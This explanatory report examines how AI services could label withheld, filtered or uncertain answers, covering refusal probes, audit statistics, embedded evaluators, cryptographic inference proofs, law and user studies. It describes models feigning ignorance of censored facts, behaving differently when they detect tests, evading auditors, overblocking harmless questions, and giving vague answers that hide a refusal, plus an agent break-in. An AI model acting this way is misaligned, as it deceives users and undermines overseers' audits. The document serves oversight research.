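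The two-token version was fairly reliable on 1,379 test questions. A judge model classified 97% of the responses after a refusal token as refusals (1,019 refusals and 29 answers). It also classified 14% of the responses after an answer token as refusals (46 refusals and 277 answers).

Those counts measure whether the token predicted a refusal, not whether it gave the right reason. The reasons overlapped, especially for "humanizing" requests. If someone asks the model which shares to buy, it could decline because it has no personal opinions, because it lacks current prices or because financial advice is risky. Jain and colleagues found that many such requests received another category's token.

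None of the five categories means simply that the model doesn't know a fact. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* trained its model to write "I don't know" in one fixed form that software can recognise without a judge. A developer could combine this with a safety token to get separate signals for withheld and uncertain answers.

The model still learns both signals from training examples. It picks the token that was paired with similar questions in training, and the token doesn't record what caused the reply. If a developer pairs sensitive questions with "I don't know" in those examples, the model will learn to mark withheld answers as uncertain.

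### When policy and ignorance mix

Two separate facts matter for each question, whether the model knows the answer and whether a rule forbids giving it:

| | No rule forbids the answer | A rule forbids the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Answer | Withheld |
| The model doesn't know the answer | Uncertain | Both reasons apply |

A three-way label doesn't fit a question that the model may be unable to answer and would refuse anyway. If a student asks how to extract an obscure toxin, the model might refuse before anyone can find out whether it could have answered. A student who sees "withheld" might infer that the model could have given the method, while one who sees "uncertain" might infer that the provider would have allowed an answer.

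A model can also sound ignorant about something it knows. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied open models from Chinese companies, whose training makes them suppress facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes stated these facts correctly, so they had learned them. The researchers wrote 90 questions with known answers, put them to two censored Qwen3 models, and asked each model to judge whether its own replies were false. Each did nearly as well at this as an uncensored model.

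This result is better than models' poor explanations of their refusals would suggest. Judging whether a statement is true may be easier than explaining where it came from. A provider could use such a check to catch some false claims of ignorance, but the evidence covers only two models and one kind of subject. The check also wouldn't show whether a rule or an ordinary mistake produced the false reply.

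A model may also be unable to answer because its developer left dangerous material out of the training data. Anthropic trained Opus 5 without cybersecurity tasks, so it may be unable to do some of them. If it then says "I don't know how", that would be accurate, even though Anthropic's choice caused the gap. Measuring the model's confidence can't reveal this, because missing knowledge looks the same whether or not someone left it out on purpose. Only the developer's records of what it excluded could show that the gap was deliberate.

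Safety rules can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tests for this by asking harmless questions about images, sometimes with an added instruction to refuse unsafe requests. Since none of the questions is unsafe, any refusal on safety grounds must be a side effect of the instruction. A provider could run the same comparison on its own system prompts to learn how often a safety rule produces refusals when the only possible problem is missing information.

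### Reading the signals inside a model

People with access to a model's internal activity can look for the difference there, before it appears in the text. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question was about something that doesn't exist or that nobody could support, and another was about something real but sensitive. For example, the first might be a request for a fictional person's phone number, and the second a request for a real private individual's number. The other two were similar questions that the model should answer.

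The researchers used three small open models, each in its original form and in a version with extra training in both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they subtracted the average activity on the answerable questions from the average activity on the refused ones, which gave a direction like those in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where the directions matched best.

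The two kinds of refusal therefore overlap here too but are not identical. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first commits to refusing and that the later layers add the reason. If so, the later layers are where to look for a signal that could support a label.

They also trained probes on the models' internal activity. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 81% to 86% accurate when tested on ignorance. A probe trained on ignorance was only 58% to 63% accurate when tested on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. A provider that used a safety probe to detect withheld answers would therefore flag many uncertain ones too. It would need a probe trained to tell the two apart, and these figures don't measure how well that would work.

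Real questions would probably be harder. The researchers kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, which removed most borderline cases. Many of the unanswerable questions also involved invented names or things, and recognising a made-up name may be easier than noticing a gap in knowledge of real toxins. Users can't run any of this on a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT, but the provider can, as Anthropic does with its cybersecurity probe for Opus 5.

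### How much a three-way label could honestly claim

A detector that labels missing answers as "withheld" or "uncertain" is less reliable when it assigns the rarer label, so a provider would have to test it separately for each product. Suppose a toxicology app produces 1,000 missing answers, of which 900 are withheld and 100 uncertain, and the detector classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will label 180 answers "uncertain", and half of those labels will be wrong. In a pub quiz app, the proportions might be reversed, and the "withheld" labels would then be the unreliable ones.

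"Filtered" is the only label that providers can support well today, and some already do. "Withheld" is reasonable when the answer conflicts with a written rule the provider can cite, such as a ban in the system prompt. For refusals that come from training, a provider could use a category token to justify the label "the model declined, probably for safety reasons", as long as it had measured how often the category was right.

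"Uncertain" is the label with the weakest support as an explanation of what caused a reply. A provider could more safely report what it measured, for example that the model gave conflicting answers when asked five times. That would be true even if a rule had also influenced the replies. Generating five answers would cost roughly five times as much as generating one, so a provider might run the check only on short factual questions or when the user asks for it.

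Some cases would still need a separate label, such as "no answer, reason unclear". It would apply to the student's question about extracting the obscure toxin, and to any "I don't know" on a subject that the developer had cut from the training data without recording what was removed. Providers may not like admitting that the reason is unclear, but putting these cases in one of the three categories would give users a definite reason that nobody had established.

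## Whether a label can be verified

Even if a provider could establish exactly why each answer was missing, users would have to take its word for it. The provider also has reasons to prefer some labels to others. "The model lacked the information" sounds better than "our filter made a mistake", and the provider can charge more for an answer labelled as coming from an expensive model.

### False, absent and vague labels

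A label is false if the pharmacology student sees "uncertain" after a filter blocked the question, or sees the selected model's name on an answer another model wrote. It is missing if the provider weakened the answer without telling the student. A true label can also be too vague to use. For example, "content filter" alone leaves the student unsure whether to reword the question, remove a file or switch products.

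A false label is harder to catch than a vague one, which anyone can spot by reading it, but somebody can test its claim against the response data or a log. Asking the model whether the label is true is a poor test. When Cai and colleagues used a system prompt to tell three open models not made by Meta that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models became much less reliable at naming themselves. Even without that prompt, they gave correct technical details about themselves less than 5% of the time.

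A wrongly omitted label is the hardest failure to detect because honest providers also show no label on most answers. A provider could make omissions testable by adding a field to every reply, such as "no filter acted and nothing altered this answer". If that statement were false, the user could point to it rather than to a missing label.

### Looking for a 0.03% event

Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Suppose a provider weakens that share of requests at random. If *p* is the share and *n* the number of requests an auditor sends, then:

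chance of at least one weakened answer = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0003), or about 10,000 requests. Someone who makes 20 requests a day would need about 16 months. After 1,000 requests, the chance is 26%.

The auditor would also have to recognise the weakened answer. If 5% of answers are poor for ordinary reasons, 10,000 requests will produce about 500 poor answers and three weakened ones. The number of ordinary poor answers typically varies by about 22 between batches, so three more won't stand out. The last column below gives the number of requests needed for a three-in-four chance of noticing that the share of poor answers has risen above 5%. These numbers hold only if weakened answers are always poor and the auditor already knows the 5% figure, which would take a lot of testing to establish.

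| Share of requests weakened | Requests for a 95% chance of meeting one | Requests to notice the extra poor answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 10,000 | about 3 million |
| 1% | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 10% | about 30 | about 50 |

Anthropic, though, expected the effect to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An auditor outside that group could send millions of requests without receiving a weakened answer. If a laboratory in the group had 10% of its requests affected, it would probably receive a weakened answer within its first 30 requests and could notice a pattern within days.

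The laboratory would have difficulty explaining the pattern, since the model might just be bad at designing training pipelines. It could ask a partner in another field to send the same questions from the partner's account. If the partner got better answers, the account probably mattered. If both got poor answers, either the safeguard was reacting to the subject or the model was bad at the task.

Statistical tests for substituted models don't detect substitution at rates nearly this low. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect substitution in 10% of requests, more than 300 times the Fable 5 figure. It did so at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

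### When the system recognises an auditor

These calculations assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other user. Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could recognise an audit because the prompts resemble known tests or because the same prompt keeps arriving. Refusal audits are easy to recognise in both ways, because researchers publish their prompts and repeat them. If a provider recognised nine in ten audit requests and answered those honestly, the auditor would need about 100,000 requests instead of 10,000, and no number would be enough if the provider recognised them all.

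Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. There is no comparable evidence against Anthropic or OpenAI. But an AI system may treat an auditor differently even if nobody intends to deceive, for example when many risky questions from one account trigger extra checks.

A model can also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main limits of testing a finished model from outside. A model that recognises a refusal audit might refuse less than usual, or explain its refusals more candidly, even if nobody at the provider intended it to.

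Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by using ordinary people's accounts, realistic questions and only a few requests per account. Better still, they can choose which replies to examine after the provider has sent them, when it is too late to treat them specially. That requires some record of what happened, which most of the remedies below are meant to supply.

### Logs and researcher access

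An auditor with access to the provider's internal logs wouldn't have to sample replies. If the software records when it applies a steering vector, the auditor can find and count every such reply, and compare the record of each block with the label the user saw.

Logs contain private conversations, so someone has to remove or protect personal details. They are also enormous, and outside researchers who investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers considered these agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Searching the logs for one data field is much simpler than reconstructing an attack, but deciding whether thousands of refusals were reasonable would raise the same problem.

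The auditor also has to trust that the log is complete. A provider could help by publishing a *hash* of each day's log, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered an entry. Users who had saved their replies could check that the log included them. The hash would expose any edits the provider made after learning what an auditor was looking for, but it would not show whether an entry was false when it was recorded.

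Researcher access usually means a dataset or a special account, not full access to the company's systems. It lets several groups study the same question and check one another's work, but they can only analyse what the provider shares, and the provider can easily recognise a special account. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines for research on systemic risks. That right covers an AI assistant only to the extent that the European Commission designates the assistant, or its search function, as one of these services.

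### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company can examine its code and talk to its staff. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger assessment of this kind, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

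Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish. The problem with Accenture is its business ties to Anthropic. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

On 5 November, METR published its first report from inside Anthropic, about how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore get an informed outsider's judgement and a fairly clear idea of how much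 of it they can't check.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. Their assignments are narrow:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the people controlling them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
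- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in one large training run and test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Critics doubt that this is employee-like access. If an employee not approved by OpenAI contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both points, along with OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

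Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right, though Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm information and how that limits its conclusions.

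None of these assignments covers the refusals and labels that users see. METR's access at Anthropic might let it find the code for a hidden safeguard. But without customer data, METR couldn't tell a particular laboratory which of the answers it received had been weakened, and users would still rely on METR's word and on Anthropic's continued cooperation.

### Signed records and trusted hardware

A provider could send each user a digitally signed record with the reply, listing the model that wrote the reply, the filters that ran and their results. Anyone could check that the provider had signed the record and that nobody had changed it since. Signing takes very little computation, but a signed record can still be false. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint on verifying commercial AI services, rejects signed records because the company under suspicion is the one that signs them.

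Signed records are still useful because they stop the provider from later denying what it reported. If the student's record reads "no filter acted" and an embedded evaluator later finds that one did, the student has written evidence of a false label. Users could also pool their records to check a log for missing entries. The records would do little to expose a provider that put the same false information in both its logs and the signed records.

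Trusted hardware lets users verify more. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, and sign a fingerprint of that program with a key from the chip's maker. The signature shows the user that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, and if independent reviewers have read the program, the user also learns what it does. Cai and colleagues consider this much less of a drag on performance than cryptographic proofs, but it requires the provider to use certain equipment.

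Song objects that users then have to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from clues such as timing. Song also notes that the approach doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium chips, and Anthropic runs Claude on both. The signature also doesn't cover machines outside the protected area. If the biology classifier runs on an ordinary server in front of the model, the student could verify the model but not the filter that blocked the question.

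### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so the provider can't swap them later. For each reply, the provider then computes a proof that those weights produced the reply from the given prompt. A *zero-knowledge* proof shows this without revealing the weights. A provider that secretly altered the prompt or added a steering vector couldn't produce a valid proof for the original computation.

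These proofs used to be far too slow for ordinary use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, at 388 seconds for one run of a small model. The paper proposes checking a random path through the computation instead, which takes milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also checks only part of the computation, on a much larger model.

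*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every step for a medium-sized open model. Solberg also describes FlashProve, which Anthropic built and demonstrated on Meta's open Llama 4 Maverick. Song's FlashProve-Next is a separate project meant to leave a company's normal software unchanged.

| System | Model | Proving speed | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | One complete run |
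| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds | 5 of 163 parts |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Every step, including how the reply ended |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 111 tokens a second | By default, one token per proof |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | A random sample of steps |

The systems ran on different equipment and prove different things, so the figures in the table aren't directly comparable. The 1,259 seconds leave out a special run of the model that took 97.4% of the total time, which implies at least 13 hours for one response. That system's three random checks are enough to catch a provider that swapped the whole model, but they would have only about a 2% chance of catching a change confined to one of the 163 parts, such as a steering vector added at a single layer.

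Solberg's figures are the most encouraging for an auditor. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, so proving every reply would be very expensive. But a provider could save the data needed for proofs and prove only the replies that an auditor picks afterwards. Proving one in 1,000 would add about 4% to 5% to the computing bill. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, the 10,000 checks needed to find a 0.03% event would cost about $640. Unlike the auditor reviewing poor answers, this one wouldn't have to judge quality, because the provider couldn't prove the altered replies.

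This works only for a model served in Solberg's form, which uses whole-number arithmetic so that every result is exactly repeatable. On one test, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so they leak information about a closed model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, and the auditor's 10,000 checks would produce half that many.

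FlashProve hides the weights, but it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as a valid shorter reply. An output classifier could stop the student's explanation halfway, and the proof would still pass. Song's first version doesn't cover outside classifiers unless the provider commits to each one separately. At its default setting, it would also accept replies in which the provider had replaced just under half the tokens. Song can lower that limit to 10%, but this takes about 6.6 times as much proving work.

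A valid proof also doesn't show that the provider's policy is fair. Song's system can verify that the model followed a hidden system prompt without revealing the prompt. If the prompt tells the model to be vague about training pipelines, a vague answer passes the check. Likewise, a proof could show the student that the same toxin classifier is applied to everyone, even if there is no good reason for it to block an undergraduate question. To judge the policy, someone would have to read the rules or measure how many harmless questions they block.

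### The law in December 2026

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act is the closest European law comes to requiring a useful label. It applies when a hosting service removes, hides or demotes something a user provided, or suspends the user's service or account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The service must give a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts, the rule it applied, whether it used automation and how the user can challenge the decision.

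That label would be very useful to the student, but it probably doesn't apply to a refusal. A hosting service stores information that users provide, whereas a chatbot's missing answer is something the provider chose not to produce. The student would have a better claim if the provider deleted a custom assistant the student had published, and perhaps if it suspended the student's account. Whether an assistant that stores people's chats counts as a hosting service is debatable, but even if it does, a refusal doesn't remove anything the user has stored.

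The EU AI Act doesn't give users a general right to know why an AI system withheld an answer. Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to mark artificial content so that software can detect it, but not to explain a withheld answer. Article 53 entitles developers who build on a general-purpose model to information about its capabilities and limitations, but not to an explanation of each block. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems and significantly affect them, such as a rejected job application, but this doesn't cover a refusal to answer a question about pufferfish.

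A European user may learn more through data protection law, which gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. A safety flag attached to someone's account is arguably personal data. The law allows exceptions, and the company's reply could take a month or more, but it might reveal a filter that no label mentioned.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. "I can't help with that" would rarely be deceptive, because the user can see that the system hasn't answered. The case for deception is stronger if a company sells access to one model and answers with a cheaper one without telling users, or if its product responds that it has no information when a rule blocked the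 answer. Disclosing the practice deep in a long technical document might not be a sufficient defence.

Only the Commission can enforce that law, but many states let consumers sue under similar laws. Both routes are easier when a company has made a false statement than when it has left something out, which is another argument for including a field on every reply. The Commission opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies in 2026, and California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro describes the California case as being about loss of control over AI agents, not labels.

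State laws on advanced AI focus on catastrophic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar focus. Neither act requires an audit of ordinary refusals. New York City requires yearly independent audits of automated hiring tools, but those audits check for bias.

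None of these laws clearly requires a provider to label an ordinary refusal. Deception law could apply to a false label or an undisclosed substitution. The outside audits that AI companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026 are voluntary, so users couldn't rely on them to demand an explanation.

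## Whether labels help the people who read them

Even a true label that outsiders can verify may not help the people who read it. Supporters often say that labels build trust, which can mean several things. A provider may want people to trust its product more. A safety researcher would rather people relied on right answers and checked wrong ones. The pharmacology student mostly wants to finish the essay and needs to know what to do next.

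These aims can conflict. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which an apology affected how people judged an AI system that had failed, but an apology alone wouldn't help the student get past a block. An honest "I'm not sure" might lower the student's trust but improve the essay. So an experiment that measures only satisfaction can't show whether a label helped.

### The refusal people like best

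Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of denying a user's request in *As an AI language model, I cannot*. Participants found brief denials without a reason more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than denials that gave more information or pointed to something else.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States. Participants put neutral questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", to a simulated chatbot. They also got a role to play, either harmless (a medical student) or harmful (someone writing a speech against vaccines). Each person rated four full answers and one example of each of four kinds of refusal, on scales from 1 to 7. These averages follow from the published regression results:

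| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Seemed transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Vague answer that doesn't mention refusing | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

The researchers call the vague answer "partial compliance", which they define as a response that looks cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and includes no statement that anything is missing. Of the four kinds of refusal, people therefore preferred the one that gave them the least information about what the system had withheld. They also rated it the most transparent, although it scored only 0.16 points higher than a refusal with a reason, and that difference may be due to chance.

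Participants noticed that the vague answers fell short, rating them about 1.3 points less compliant than full answers, compared with 4.2 points for bare refusals. But a reader who notices that an answer is vague still doesn't know whether the writer left something out on purpose.

These results are weak evidence against labels, because the vague answer hid the refusal but also gave some information about the subject, which the explained refusal did not. People may have liked the information and not cared about the concealment. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test a vague answer with an added sentence about what it leaves out. Zheng and colleagues did not test that version, which matters most for models trained with safe completion. If the extra sentence lowers satisfaction only a little, providers have no good reason to omit it.

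The participants also had no real need for the answers. A student with an essay due might like a vague paragraph less after finding nothing in it to use.

### Preferring a wrong answer to none

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed each of 599 people a set of prepared replies to 18 factual questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group saw no refusals, and the other four saw either two or four, with or without a short reason. Apart from the refusals, half of the replies in every group were right and half were wrong.

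On a scale from 1 to 5, people were most satisfied with right answers, less with wrong ones and least with refusals. They rated the wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the right ones. This means many people had some idea which answers were poor and still preferred them to no answer.

Training a model on ratings like these could reward guessing, as most tests do. But the programs that score replies during training don't always score them the way users do. The six that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked the vague answer last among the refusals, and several ranked bare refusals first when the user's purpose was harmful.

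A provider might also fear that open refusals will put people off the whole product. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues gives some reassurance. Average satisfaction over the 18 replies was 3.38 in the group without refusals and 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals, which people rated 1.91 on average. The two low scores are enough to explain the drop:

2/18 × (3.38 − 1.91) ≈ 0.16

The dislike apparently didn't spread to the other 16 replies. All five groups also gave the system similar overall ratings for warmth, competence, trust and intention to use it. But the typical session lasted under 17 minutes, and a subscriber who gets refusals every week may be less forgiving.

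People with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that sometimes refused. They also saw a smaller difference in accuracy between right and wrong answers. They may therefore be among the readers who most need to be told when a system doesn't know.

### What "I'm not sure" changes

Stated uncertainty is easier to judge than refusals, because researchers can check whether people end up with better answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. In two of those groups, half the replies began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's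 not clear, but it seems...").

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wanted to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people more accurate but less keen to use the system, so their trust was better placed but lower overall. A company that chose its wording by how much people want to return would pick the impersonal hedge, which had no statistically reliable effect on accuracy. But the difference in accuracy between first-person hedges (72.8%) and impersonal ones (67.9%) was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that first-person hedges are better for accuracy.

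The hedges were also random, appearing as often on right answers as on wrong ones, so they couldn't show people which answers to doubt. They probably helped because the AI was wrong half the time, which made any prompt to look elsewhere useful. Suppose a hedge leads 10% of people to ignore the AI and look for the answer themselves, with a 74% chance of success. If the AI is right 50% of the time, overall accuracy rises by 2.4 percentage points. If it is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls by 2.1 points. An assistant that is usually right therefore needs calibrated hedges, or they will lead people to abandon right answers.

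Small changes in wording can have a large effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different phrases:

| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The gap between 4% and 52% is far too large to be. "I'm not sure" was also the most common hedge that chat models wrote in the same research. If a model uses that phrase when it has a 60% chance of being right, most of the answers people discard will be correct. A provider could test its phrases on users and replace the ones that lead people to discard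 mostly correct answers.

Leaving out the hedge can also harm readers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments, four of them preregistered, with 3,132 people. They chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. Access to the advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to withhold judgement, whether they had asked for the advice or simply saw it on the screen.

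The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. When the researchers paid for correct answers, the share of people who admitted they didn't know rose only from 3% to 8%.

The researchers chose questions that the model usually got wrong, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users are misled. But they suggest that a person who has read a fluent answer rarely returns to "I don't know" unprompted. An "uncertain" label hidden behind a menu would probably come too late. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the first-person hedges came at the start of the reply, where people would read them before the answer.

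### When an answer has no label

Fact-check labels on news can have a side effect called the *implied truth effect*. When some false headlines have warnings, readers may find the unmarked ones more believable, as if somebody had checked and approved them. Labels on some AI answers might also make the unlabeled answers more believable.

Readers can reasonably trust answers without an "uncertain" label somewhat more, but they should not treat them as almost certainly right. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and labels 120 of the wrong answers and 80 of the right ones "uncertain". Of the 800 unlabeled answers, 80 are wrong, so their error rate is 10%, compared with 20% overall. The absence of a "filtered" label, however, gives readers no information about accuracy.

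The experiments on AI show little sign of a strong effect. Nahar and colleagues found that participants rated a system's answers about equally accurate whether it refused none, two or four of the 18 questions. Participants apparently didn't take refusals as a sign that the system was more careful with its other answers.

In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were right about as often on unhedged replies (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). Both figures are well above the 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges, so the hedges may have made people more careful in general. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of unhedged replies, slightly more than the 80.9% in the group without hedges, as the implied truth effect would predict. Kim and colleagues did not test these comparisons, which combine results from separate analyses. One participant did describe the effect: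 "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

One remedy is to label every answer, including those with nothing to report. That works well in the response data, where an auditor can check it. On the screen, "No filter acted on this answer" could make matters worse, because a hurried reader may think the answer has passed a check. "Nobody has checked this answer for accuracy" is safer, but people would soon stop reading it if it appeared under every reply. The evidence for the implied truth effect here is weak, so it seems better to keep routine statuses in the data and show notices only for exceptions.

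### Repeated notices and empty reasons

Blocks that are rare for most people can become routine for some. A biology student may get more in a week than most users get in a year. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a stated reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when people saw two refusals in 18 replies, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when they saw four, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

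The researchers measured satisfaction, not whether people read the reasons, so this doesn't prove that people had begun to ignore them. The refusals used only two stock explanations, that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. People who saw four refusals got each explanation twice, and may have realised that the wording made no difference to what they could do. More specific reasons might stay useful for longer, since they would change with the cause. The surest remedy is to block fewer harmless questions, because better wording can't do much for someone whose harmless questions keep being refused.

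In the same experiment, the researchers assigned the reasons themselves, so participants could not learn from "I found conflicting information" what any model had found. The message still helped to raise satisfaction when refusals were rare. An invented reason was evidently enough to make a refusal more acceptable, although nobody compared these invented reasons with real ones.

A provider could therefore improve its satisfaction scores with an uninformative explanation. "We declined this request to keep you safe" would fit almost any refusal. Anthropic's sample explanation for a `cyber` block at least names the kind of harm. A simple test is whether the provider could print the same sentence after every block. If so, readers can't use it to choose a next step.

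Providers can test notices on users before adopting them, but they have to measure whether the notices help people act. The experiments by Nahar and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues measured what people thought of a refusal, not whether they then found an answer. Neither experiment included a notice that another model had replied, which is the main kind of notice Claude users now see. The claim that labels help people act is sensible, but it rests mostly on reasoning.

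### Three notices for one blocked question

Suppose the student asks how tetrodotoxin acts on nerves, and a biology classifier blocks the question before the model reads it. The app doesn't switch models automatically, but the student can choose another model that would answer. The provider is considering three notices. The bare refusal is:

> I can't help with that.

The safety message is:

> To keep everyone safe, we can't complete this request. We're sorry for the inconvenience.

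The specific notice is:

> A biology filter blocked this question before the model read it. This can happen with harmless questions. You can try another model or report a mistake.

| What the student wants to know | Bare refusal | Safety message | Specific notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a rule stop the answer? | Unclear | Apparently | Yes, a filter did |
| Does the model know the answer? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, because it never read the question |
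| Have I asked for something dangerous? | Unclear | It sounds like it | Not necessarily |
| Is another model worth trying? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Can I object? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

After the bare refusal, the student might reword the question, start a new chat or switch models. If only switching works and the student tries these in random order, they will need two attempts on average, compared with one after the specific notice.

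The safety message could be the least useful of the three. The student may believe that the subject is forbidden and stop looking, even in a textbook. But users would probably rate the message higher than the bare refusal because it is polite and appears to give a reason, so a provider that tested only satisfaction might well choose it.

The specific notice also has drawbacks. An attacker can tell from it that the filter acted, but not which words triggered it. It is longer, so the provider might put "Try another model" on a button and move the explanation below it. It also wouldn't suit every conversation. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) treats refusals in mental health support as part of a continuing conversation. Someone in distress may need the assistant to keep talking or to suggest a person to call, and a button offering another model could feel like a dismissal.

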